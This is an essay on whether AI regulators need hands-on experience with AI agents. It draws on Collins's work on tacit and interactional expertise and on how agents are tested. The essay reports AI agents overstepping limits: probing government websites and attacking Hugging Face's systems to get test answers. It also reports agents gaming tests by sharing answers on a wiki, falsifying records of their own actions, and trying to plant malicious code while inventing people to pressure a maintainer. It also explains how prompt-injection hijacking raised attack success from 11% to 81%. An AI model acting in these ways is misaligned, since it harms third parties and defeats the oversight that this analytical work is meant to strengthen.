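# Do AI regulators need hands-on experience to oversee AI agents?

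## What overseeing AI agents involves and what counts as hands-on experience

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account, to pursue a goal over many steps. People use agents to write software, search the web, send email and buy things, and governments are deciding who should check that agents do this safely. Most people who know agents well work for the companies that make them. A regulator can try to get that knowledge first-hand by having its own staff build, run or test agents, or it can rely on staff who have done none of this but understand the people who have.

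### An incident on government websites

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in ways it had not expected. The agents had accessed public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI said it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public information and no change to the SEC's systems. Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, used a stronger word, "unauthorized", for the access. Even the basic description was open to dispute, because it is unclear whether a machine has broken in if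 it reads public pages by a route the site's owner never intended.

A case abroad was more serious. A day before OpenAI's disclosure, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that Australia had disclosed an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to non-public government information.

Some of the American evidence came from Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI systems, which found traces of agents in public data and took them to OpenAI. Transluce's fuller account, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), reconstructs what happened on a Department of Education website that publishes civil rights statistics about schools. On 17 June agents sent the site more than 200,000 requests. One was a crude, failed attempt to get past the site's filters. The Department later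 said it had seen no impact.

The agents appear to have tried to break into a government database because it held the answer to a test question, and they probably had not set out to attack anything. Cable and colleagues noticed that the requests asked for one school year, one type of bullying and a handful of states. This combination matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of how well an AI model can find obscure facts on the web. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors for each student reported as a victim of racial harassment or bullying. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", presumably for OpenAI, and 99.6% of those fitted the question.

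### What an investigator would have to know

Suppose an official at the Department had been given the case. The agents had sent their requests through a public web archive in Portugal, so the Department's logs presumably showed the archive as the source, not OpenAI. If the official had never tested an agent, 200,000 queries about bullied children would look like an attack on school records. An official who had run such tests would be more likely to suspect that an agent was stuck on a test question, and would know where to look for the question.

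Outside evidence may not show why agents acted as they did, though. In the 40 seconds before the attempted break-in, the agents sent several odd requests, and Cable and colleagues could not tell what these were for without the agents' own reasoning. That reasoning is in the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote, did and received during a task, which the developer holds. To learn more, the official needs the legal power to demand transcripts and the skill to read them.

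An investigation of a related incident gives some idea of how much skill this work takes. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. They found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, so a reader who took the transcripts at face value would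 sometimes have been misled.

The visit was planned for two days. OpenAI invited the three back twice, first to answer their questions about how it had compiled the data, and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. This is probably the episode's best evidence for the value of practical experience. An investigator without it could have accepted the first batch of files and written a confident report on them.

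But some of the limits METR describes came from OpenAI's control over the review rather than from a lack of skill. OpenAI decided which dates were in scope and could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says that, except where noted, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. Hiring more government engineers would not remove such restrictions, but a power to compel records might.

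Some useful investigation of agents has required very little access. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used a wiki to trade answers on a timed test. OpenAI had stayed quiet about it for weeks, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) recounts that within a few hours of the Reuters story, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing other sites that the report had not mentioned. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for odd names and phrases that the other agents reused. An online group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. He needed practice in using an agent and a good idea of what to ask it, but no laboratory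 or inside knowledge of OpenAI. He could not learn this way why the agents did what they did.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

An AI model by itself is a program that receives text or images and produces text. It cannot open a web page. The harness is the software around the model that makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. When the model outputs a request to fetch a page, the harness fetches the page and feeds the contents back to the model. The model uses them to produce its next output, and the loop continues until the task ends or something stops it.

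A plain chatbot gives an answer to a person, who reads it and decides what to do. Someone who oversees chatbots can therefore learn a good deal by collecting answers and checking whether they are false, biased or dangerous. An agent acts directly, through whatever accounts and tools it has, and often nobody looks at the steps in between. Any one of the ordinary requests to the Department of Education would have been harmless. Their number and the one request of a different kind deserved attention, and an overseer can see both only by looking at the whole run.

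The harness can also change while the model stays the same. A model that may be harmless with a browser that can only read pages poses different risks with a payment account and a password store. A test result for "the model" is therefore little evidence about a product built on it unless the tester knows which tools the agent had, what it could do without asking permission, and how long it could keep running. The people an agent affects may also have no dealings with its maker. The Department of Education, for example, had not bought anything from OpenAI or agreed to take part in a test.

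### Five oversight tasks

"Oversight" covers several jobs, and they call for different knowledge.

Overseeing AI agents starts with writing rules. A rule that companies must report incidents has to define an incident, which is hard. OpenAI told the Associated Press that when it notifies an organisation about unexpected model behaviour, this does not necessarily mean that a security incident took place. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out the company's voluntary reporting scheme. OpenAI published it on 16 September 2026, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. An official who wanted to make a similar scheme compulsory would have to decide whether 200,000 requests to a public database count as an incident, and would need some sense of how often agents do such things.

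Testing before release means finding out what an agent can do and what it tends to do while there is still time to change it. The tester has to choose tasks, supply a harness and judge whether a poor result is due to a weak model or a flawed test.

Supervising agents in use differs from testing them, because they meet situations that no tester anticipated. The overseer depends on logs, alarms and reports from the firm, and must know what the firm could record if it wanted to.

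The fourth task is investigating incidents, which means tracing a harm back to its cause, as in the cases above. Investigators should also judge the remedy. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI said in October 2026 it would stop giving its most advanced ("frontier") models internet access during training. An official would need to know enough to ask whether the change also covers testing, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened, and what it does about agents that customers already use.

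The last part of oversight is enforcement, which means demanding documents, ordering changes, imposing fines and going to court. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of US states including Alabama wrote to OpenAI to demand transparency and accountability, according to The Jerusalem Post. Lawyers can do much of the enforcement work without ever having used an agent, provided they have a technical witness they trust.

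Several kinds of organization share these tasks today. The European Union's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the European Commission can fine them. Regulators for sectors such as finance and medicine apply their existing rules to the firms that use agents. AI safety institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test advanced models but usually have no power to make or enforce rules.

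### Four levels of experience

Operational experience means practice in building, running, testing or investigating the regulated technology, rather than reading about it. People who say that regulators need to be "hands-on" with agents may mean any of four levels of experience.

Using agents is the easiest kind of hands-on experience to get. An official who gives an agent real work, such as sorting 300 licence applications, soon learns how it can misread an instruction or report unfinished work as done. But the official sees mostly the result and little of how the agent produced it.

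To test an agent, a tester builds tasks with known answers, runs the agent on them many times and reads the transcripts to check whether the scores are misleading. Much of the skill is in elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test.

Building agents can mean training a model, which at the frontier only a few rich companies can afford. Far more often it means writing a harness for a model that somebody else trained, which a small government team could do. Whoever writes the harness decides which tools the agent gets, when it must stop and ask a person, and what gets logged. Making these decisions teaches them which of a company's excuses are plausible, which could help an official check, for example, a company's claim that it could not have logged something.

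Running agents in production means keeping them working continuously for real users with real accounts. At this scale, rare failures occur that never appeared in tests, and somebody has to decide which alarms need a response and how to halt an agent halfway through a job. Hardly any regulator will have done this. Such experience doesn't guarantee that an operator will notice problems, though. OpenAI runs agents for a great many customers, but it did not notice the Hugging Face attack until well after the threat was over, according to the Reuters account that The Jerusalem Post cites.

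Not every official needs all of these levels of experience. Someone who drafts reporting rules may need to have used agents and talked at length with people who run them. A pre-release test requires someone who has done testing, though that person could be a contractor. Investigation seems to require the most experience, because investigators have to identify what is missing from the evidence as well as interpret what is there. How well talking with practitioners can substitute for practice depends partly on how much of the skill is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down.

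### Who should hold the expertise

In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes argue that agencies should hire computer scientists, software engineers and AI researchers to work alongside their existing lawyers and subject specialists. In their main example, lawyers would question a language model to see how it interprets a legal duty, and engineers would automate the exercise so that the agency could run it on a large sample and score the results. They also propose that agencies use AI agents to make a first assessment of permit and licence applications. Of the four levels of hands-on experience, these proposals involve using and testing, and perhaps a little building.

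It matters what Nay and Paredes want regulators' technical expertise for. They say regulators must keep detecting and preventing harm, but they expect technically stronger agencies to "grow increasingly comfortable" with changing rules to make room for advanced AI. Both work for Norm Ai, a company that sells AI for legal and compliance work, and Paredes is a former SEC commissioner. Someone mainly worried about agents breaking into databases might hire the same engineers but give them quite different work.

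Moritz von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, is more wary of where the knowledge comes from. Von Knebel accepts that perhaps only people close to frontier development can foresee some of the risks, but argues that a state which leaves all the judging to them has given up public accountability. The brief recommends building capacity inside the regulator while also drawing on industry through channels such as temporary staff exchanges and expert panels, with safeguards against capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees. Its most useful point is that a regulator that learns nothing from borrowed experts before they leave may end up more dependent than before. This is plausible, but the brief supports it with examples rather than measurements of regulators that did and did not build their own capacity.

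Others doubt that government should try to have the technical skill itself. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find better methods, and government can withdraw the licence of any that fails. The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a voluntary version, in which private bodies that government authorises and oversees would certify AI developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

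Private bodies can pay engineers market rates and change their tests without waiting for a legislature. But a company that chooses its own examiner may prefer a lenient one. Hadfield and Ball both rely on government to guard against this by overseeing the private bodies, which in Hadfield's scheme means monitoring results. Whether officials with no practical experience could do that depends on how visible bad results are. The agents tried to get past the Department of Education's filters on 17 June, and Transluce told the Department about it on 25 September, 100 days later.

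## What can be learned only by doing, and what can be learned from those who do

Regulators who have never built or run an agent have to learn about agents from people who have. How much they can learn this way depends on how much of their knowledge practitioners can put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term "tacit knowledge" in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say which features they recognised. Polanyi also worked out that cyclists stay upright by steering into the fall, along a curve that tightens as the bicycle slows. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and memorising it does not stop a beginner from falling off.

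Physics Today's *learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who call knowledge explicit if people can express it in words or symbols, and so store and copy it. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. A regulator can ask a company's engineers to write down what they know but haven't recorded, but to learn what they can't put into words, the regulator has to spend time with them or do some of the work.

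### Lasers and bombs

The best-known study of tacit knowledge in science is by Harry Collins, a British sociologist. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser, from a Canadian design. Scientists who relied on published papers alone failed, according to a later passage by Collins quoted by Commoncog, a blog about expertise. Those who succeeded had all been in personal contact with someone who had a working laser. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins added that it did not help to talk to a go-between who knew about the laser but had never built one.

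The papers did not mention that the lead between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short. Some builders kept it short only because they had copied the layout of a working machine. They did not know that the length mattered, so they could not have told anyone else that it did.

Some of the missing knowledge was withheld rather than tacit. *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) describes laser scientists who felt bound to let competitors see their machines but were very careful about what they said. An outsider cannot easily distinguish knowledge that experts cannot express from knowledge they would rather keep to themselves. A legal power to demand answers helps only with knowledge that experts are withholding.

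MacKenzie and Spinardi studied a much larger project, the design of nuclear weapons, and summarised their findings in The Independent. The Manhattan Project's physicists expected the hard part to be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought a bomb would be too easy to design. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

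A regulator's situation is closer to the one MacKenzie and Spinardi described after the United States stopped test explosions in 1992. Warheads change as they age, and somebody has to decide whether a given change matters. Each year fewer of the people deciding would have taken a weapon all the way to a full test. MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether judgment would survive in people who had only the documents, but left the question open. It is a good question for regulators, since an inspector also spends much of the day deciding whether an oddity matters.

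### Expertise without practice

Someone copying a laser has to build one that works, but regulators mostly judge what other people make, and Collins came to believe that judging requires much less practice than making. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years among physicists building detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding stars and black holes send out, and he went to nearly all their conferences. He could not do their calculations or help build their apparatus, but he found that he could discuss technical physics with them competently over lunch.

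*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is fluency in its language, which people acquire by talking for a long time with those who do the work. Practitioners normally have both, because they must coordinate with colleagues whose jobs they cannot do.

"Language" here covers far more than vocabulary. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to gravitational waves that he believed he had detected years before. To an outsider, the paper seems to report a major discovery. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. Physicists ignored it because Weber had lost so much credibility, and an outsider could not have learned this from any amount of reading.

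Collins and Evans also make a bolder claim, the strong interactional hypothesis. It holds that a person with the fullest possible interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They do not think such a person could do the work, but they think the person's understanding could be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments.

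Everyday scientific life gives this some support. Collins (2016) points out in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that the managers of large projects choose between technologies they do not work on themselves, and that committees at America's National Science Foundation reach technical decisions by talking, without doing experiments. But most such managers and reviewers have done practical work in a neighbouring field. Collins and Evans are unsure whether project managers count as carrying over experience from elsewhere, and say that it does not seem to matter very much. It does matter a good deal to a regulator deciding whom to hire, because if the managers' judgment comes from earlier practice, an agency needs people who have built some complicated software, even if they have never built an agent.

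### The imitation game

To test for interactional expertise, Collins and Evans adapted the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence. Three people exchange typed messages without seeing one another. The judge belongs to the group whose expertise is being tested and makes up the questions. One respondent belongs to the same group and answers honestly, while the other, the pretender, comes from outside and tries to answer as a member would. The judge compares their answers to each question, then decides which respondent is the pretender, how sure to be and why. Judges typically ask six to eight questions, according to *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021). A pretender passes if the judge cannot tell the two apart or picks the wrong one. Because a judge can guess correctly by luck, researchers usually run many games and compare how often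 members of each of two groups pass as members of the other.

Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, so they should be good at pretending to see it. In the Cardiff experiments they were indistinguishable from people with normal colour vision, according to the researchers' account in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). People with perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, are a minority living among ordinary listeners. The theory therefore predicts that they will pass as ordinary listeners more easily than ordinary listeners will pass as having perfect pitch, and Collins implies that they did. Both experiments had few participants. In a similar experiment, blind people passed as sighted far more often than sighted people passed as blind (86% against 13%).

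These participants had been listening to the other group since childhood, which no official can do with AI engineers. The trial with gravitational-wave physicists is closer to a regulator's situation. One physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them by email. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

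The result concerns only one man, and the test was lenient in some ways. The rules banned mathematical questions, nobody asked personal ones such as who had supervised the respondent's doctorate, and the organisers edited out clues of style. *Spot the physicist*, a review of Collins and Evans's book in Physics World, reports that an experimenter in the field, when asked about the ban, said mathematics was central to the work.

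In 2015 Collins tried again, suspecting that he had become rusty. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how nine people answered eight new questions. They included three astronomers and astrophysicists who worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists. Markers who did not know who had written each answer gave it between one and four points, so each respondent could score at most 32.

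| Who answered | Average mark from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | From 2 social scientists familiar with Collins's work | From 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 other physicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists rated the other physicists little higher than the social scientists, although the best of these physicists had attended seminars on the subject for years and read papers on it for review committees. If AI is similar, a good software engineer who has spent no time around agents may discuss them less sensibly than a lawyer who has spent years around them. The last column should worry regulators more, because the two social scientists with no special knowledge gave everybody roughly the same mark.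 An official in their position could not tell a company's best engineer from a confident salesman. Two markers are very few, but the result is in the direction one would expect.

### From conversation to faults

These results suggest an argument against requiring regulators to have hands-on experience building agents. A regulator's work consists largely of judging what engineers report. Judging it well requires the tacit understanding that engineers share, but regulators can acquire that understanding through long immersion in engineers' talk. The sociologist John Downer has drawn on related ideas to explain why aviation regulators rely on manufacturers' own engineers.

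The weak point is the inference that someone who talks well can also judge well. An official who reviews a test of an agent may have to notice a problem before anyone mentions it. The imitation game doesn't measure this ability, because the judge asks the questions and the pretender only has to answer them.

Collins's years among the physicists offer some evidence, though. In 2000 he argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the large American detector project. Barish maintained that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, so the extra length of LIGO's four-kilometre arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", an arrangement of the laser light that LIGO would need. It had not. Barish agreed that a new arrangement could bring new noise, but he considered this a tedious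 engineering problem, not a fundamental obstacle.

An overseer should be able to ask this kind of question of a company that has tested a model in one harness and sells it in another. But Collins had not found the weak point himself. He took the argument from Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, and understood it well enough to make the project's director answer it.

Collins did much worse when he had to work from the data. Collins and Evans describe his attempt to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis himself as futile and perhaps misguided. They also say he does not understand most of the displays in a detector's control room. So the best-documented interactional expert could ask a searching question about a test but couldn't read the instruments. The same gap would seriously limit anyone who has to supervise agents from logs.

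The study by Arsal and colleagues is closer to an inspector's task. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a busy road, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group. 221 judges read or listened to the descriptions one at a time and decided which were genuine. The judges included 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around and had an average of 13 years' experience. On a scale where zero means guessing, blind judges scored 0.94 at telling real blind people from sighted pretenders. The specialists scored 0.68, and sighted judges who had little contact with blind people scored 0.44.

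The gap between the specialists and the other sighted judges was not statistically significant. It may still be real, since there were only 39 specialists and judges could not ask follow-up questions, as they can in the original game. Even so, 13 years of professional contact gave the specialists at best a modest advantage in spotting a false account. An official who reads a company's description of its own tests faces a similar problem, and would probably do better with the right to question the people who ran those tests.

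### The dispute over practice

Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans, and Francisco Lima reject the theory more fundamentally. In *The value of practice* (2016), they argue that deep understanding depends on practice, and that how people encounter a practice determines what they can understand of it. They distinguish between people who only hear about the work, people who also see it, and people who do it. They say there is "not a single example" of full interactional expertise acquired through talk alone; Collins himself had visited the detectors.

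They also doubt that the imitation game measures the pretender's ability. Colour-blind people know that others wrongly imagine them reading traffic lights by position, so a colour-blind judge can ask about traffic lights to catch someone pretending to be colour-blind. Judges with normal vision have no such trick question ready, so colour-blind pretenders may pass because of their judges' poor questions.

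Collins and Evans accept in their reply that the judge affects the result, but note that the pretender still has to produce plausible answers. They add that watching or doing the work is an efficient way to learn a field's language but not a necessary one. As evidence, they cite a blind player of the game. When a sighted judge asked how accurately people can see where a tennis ball lands, the player answered, sensibly, that a line judge could not distinguish a ball on the line from one a millimetre outside it. This player, like the other blind players in the experiment, had lost their sight in early childhood. Collins and Evans also mention that Francis Halzen, who directs IceCube, a $270 million neutrino detector at the South Pole, had never been to the Pole. He had, however, often visited the laboratory near his university where engineers were building the components.

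Ribeiro and Lima's point about judges weakens the 86% to 13% result. Arsal and colleagues set the question themselves, so the judges' skill at asking questions could not affect the result, and sighted judges caught the blind pretenders, with a score of 0.67. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the task was different and all but one of Arsal's pretenders had been blind from birth. But they leave little support for the view that talk alone is enough.

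Collins and Evans concede in passing that a researcher who had the chance to work alongside practitioners would be a fool not to take it. For a regulator, this matters more than the philosophical question. Few agencies can spare an official for ten years of conferences. If some hands-on practice gets officials to the same understanding sooner, that is a good reason to provide it, even if Collins is right that they could manage without it.

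Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, make the opposite objection, that Collins and Evans require too much for interactional expertise. They would drop the imitation game as the test and return to an early definition, which requires enough expertise to "interact interestingly" with practitioners. They value such people for the perspectives they bring, and think that sounding like another practitioner adds little. By this standard, the administrator of a government website that agents have bombarded might belong in a discussion of agent safety, even if they couldn't pass for an AI engineer.

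Collins and Evans fear that this would produce "interactional expertise lite". They give the example of parents who became convinced that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, had caused their children's autism. The parents cared deeply and had thought hard about the subject, but they could not tell which papers specialists took seriously. Collins and Evans would ask anyone who claims interactional expertise how long they have spent among the experts and whether they can tell, without being told, which publications the experts disregard. A regulator could ask the same questions of staff who have returned from a two-week course on agents. However, there is no agreed standard for passing, and a reviewer in American Scientist (2008) complained that officials cannot learn from the theory how much interactional expertise is adequate or which experts to trust.

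### The time it takes

Collins needed about a decade of intense contact to reach his level, and Collins and Evans estimate that more ordinary fieldwork takes one or two years. The knowledge also goes out of date. One question in the 2015 test was about why to build a detector underground. Collins thought the main benefit was escaping the shifting gravitational pull of moving air, and he marked the physicists down for answering otherwise. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that effect to be small and were now more worried about tiny seismic ripples in the ground.

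Collins thought he could repair such gaps with a short conversation. It bothered him more that he no longer knew many of the physicists. When the first detection came in September 2015, he saved 104 of their emails from the first two days, written by 45 people. He roughly knew 20 of them, and a few years before he would have known perhaps 40. Without knowing the writers, he could not tell how seriously to take what they wrote, and he thought this knowledge would take years to rebuild. Agents change much faster than gravitational-wave detectors, so an official's understanding of them would presumably become outdated sooner.

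### What this implies for the five oversight tasks

None of these researchers studied the oversight of AI agents. The conclusions below are inferences from their work, and they are better supported for some tasks than for others.

Writing rules probably requires only interactional expertise. To define an incident, for example, a drafter must know what engineers consider normal behaviour in an agent, which engineers can explain. The drafter should talk to people at several companies and outside them, since what counts as normal at one company may be a bad habit.

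Testing an agent before release is a practice, like building a laser, and somebody on the team has to be able to do it. The failure of Collins's go-betweens suggests that testers should learn from people who have run such tests, not from people who have only read about them. The team therefore needs contributory expertise in testing agents, but testing has its own practical skills, so this doesn't mean testers must have trained a model.

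Supervising AI agents in use seems to need both kinds of knowledge. An official with good interactional expertise, gained by talking with practitioners, could question a company about its safeguards, much as Collins questioned Barish. Spotting a worrying pattern in the logs is more like reading the control-room displays, and an official who can only talk fluently about the work may miss the pattern.

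Practice matters most in investigations, as METR's visit to OpenAI suggested, because officials have to work out the right questions for themselves. Investigators also need to know whose account to believe. Practice alone does not teach this, and Collins learned it by knowing the people.

Enforcement lawyers can leave the technical questions to an expert witness, but they still have to choose the witness. The two social scientists who gave nearly everyone the same marks would have chosen almost at random. An agency's lawyers need enough regular contact with people who work on AI agents to know which ones others in the field trust.

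## The practical skill in testing an AI agent

A law or standard can require a test of an AI agent, but it leaves many small choices to the tester, and a poor choice can produce a wrong result that looks credible.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an agent could break into a small company's web server. A tester has to choose tasks that represent this threat, build a test environment, set up the agent's harness, and decide how long the agent may work and how many attempts it gets. The tester then runs the agent, grades the results, reads the transcripts and writes a report.

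### Tasks and environments

Testers can't let an agent attack real companies, so they usually give it "capture the flag" challenges. Each is a deliberately flawed computer system with a secret string, the flag, hidden inside. An agent that submits the flag has presumably broken in. A benchmark is a collection of such tasks with a fixed scoring method.

A standard can require testers to use a recognised benchmark, but the result may depend on which one they choose. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how government testers from eight countries and the European Commission practised testing agents together. In the part that UK AISI led, they tested two AI models on two hacking benchmarks. The better model solved about two thirds of the tasks in Intercode but only about a tenth of those in Cybench, a set of professional-level challenges. The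 choice of benchmark made more difference than anything else the testers varied. Scores close to zero or 100% suggest that the tasks are too hard or too easy to distinguish one agent from another.

The test environment also has to work, which is hard to ensure. The instructions for one Intercode task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agents needed a file from the internet that their virtual machine could not reach, although the testers could open it in an ordinary browser. Each agent failed all ten attempts at that task. A keyword search of the transcripts found signs of faults like these in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A more capable agent might have found a way round many of these faults, but they probably made the agents look weaker than they were.

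*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking for odd patterns in a trial run. Easy tasks that agents always fail may be impossible, and there may be a shortcut if agents succeed only on the hard tasks. Models increasingly respond to a situation as a possible test, and a clumsy environment makes this more likely.

Internet access is the riskiest choice at this stage. An agent may need it to install the tools a real attacker would use, but can also use it to look up answers or reach people who have nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026 with the internet open and the developers' misuse filters off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an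 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the rules. Agents also misbehaved in runs with correct prompts, so the mistake was not the whole explanation. UK AISI had no live monitoring of the test. It learned of the problem when its security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and it stopped everything within an hour of the alert. UK AISI has more practice at testing agents than almost any other government body, so practice does not prevent such mistakes. But it probably helped the staff recognise what was happening and reconstruct it afterwards.

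### The harness and the budget

Elicitation means getting a model to do its best, and testers do this largely through the harness. They choose the model's tools, instructions and memory, and they limit how many attempts it gets and how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) it can use. A standard can require "reasonable effort" in elicitation, but what is reasonable depends on the model.

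The joint exercise shows how hard it is to predict what will affect an agent's test results. Seah and colleagues expected the harness to matter, but neither rewording the agents' instructions nor removing a tool had a significant effect on how often the agents succeeded. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents ran Python from the command line instead, using 13 times as many tokens for one model on Intercode and 120 times as many for the other.

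The better model, which the testers call Model E, hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it solved hardly any more tasks when the testers doubled the limit. This may be because it often repeated itself. In the transcripts of 55% of all its runs, it restated almost the same reasoning from one step to the next at some point. Model F rarely ran out of tokens, but it gave up in about 40% of its failed runs. Both models' failed runs count the same in the score, but a tester trying to get more out of the models would treat them quite differently.

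These results are some evidence that elicitation doesn't always make a big difference. But the testers made only small changes, to two models that were fairly weak at hacking, and Seah and colleagues warn that a more capable model might make good use of a larger budget. They recommend trying several settings on a handful of tasks before the full test. Anyone can write that recommendation into a standard, but carrying it out still requires someone who can tell whether an agent is short of tokens or is repeating itself without making progress.

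### An illustrative calculation

In this invented example, an agent breaks into the server in 3% of attempts with a weak harness and in 12% with a good one. If its chance of success in one attempt is p, its chance of failing is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all 20 times is (1 − p)^20, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^20.

| | Weak harness | Good harness |
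|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 3% | 12% |
| Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts | 46% | 92% |
| Chance of 20 failures | 54% | 8% |
| Attempts needed for at least an even chance of success | 23 | 6 |

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Within 20 attempts, an attacker is almost certain to break in with the good harness and has about a 50% chance with the weak one.

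Suppose the tester used the weak harness without realising it. More likely than not, all 20 attempts fail, and the tester truthfully reports that the agent never got in. A reader who knows some statistics may point out that 20 failures can't rule out a success rate as high as about 14%, and ask for more attempts. This would make matters worse. After 1,000 attempts with the same harness, the tester would have around 30 successes and report a rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 4%. The interval accounts for chance but not for the harness, and the figure that matters, 12%, is far outside it.

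The evidence of the mistake would be in the transcripts. Perhaps the harness cut off long outputs, so the agent never saw the line it needed. In the joint exercise, this happened to 7.4% of Model E's Python outputs. Someone who had built a few harnesses would probably spot this in an afternoon and fix it, but nothing in the report alone would give a reader reason to suspect it.

### Tests that need an attacker

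In some tests the tester has to play the attacker, so the result depends partly on the tester's ingenuity. The clearest numbers are in the January 2025 *Technical Blog* on agent hijacking from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre (CAISSI since 2026). An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as an email or a web page, so that it does the attacker's task instead of the user's, or does both.

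CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of tests in which an agent works with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. Its staff first spent several days fixing bugs and adding more dangerous tasks for the attacker. They chose a model among the best at resisting known attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. Then they and colleagues from UK AISI wrote new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had set aside, so that they could not fit the attacks to the test. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked well with the other three sets of tools.

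The model had not changed. A regulator who followed a standard and ran every published attack would have reported 11%, and anyone who checked the work against the standard would have approved it. This is the best evidence available that a skilled tester can reach a very different answer from one who is only diligent. The tests covered only one model, which is now old, so we should not expect the same gap elsewhere.

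CAISI also repeated five attacks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the formula above would put the chance of success within 25 attempts at almost 100%. The average presumably reached only 80% because some of the attacker's tasks were much harder than others. For instance, it would be 80% if four attacks eventually worked and one never did. A tester should therefore apply the formula to each task separately, not to the average. The average also combines very different harms, since one task was to send a harmless email and another was to download and run a malicious program.

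### Grading

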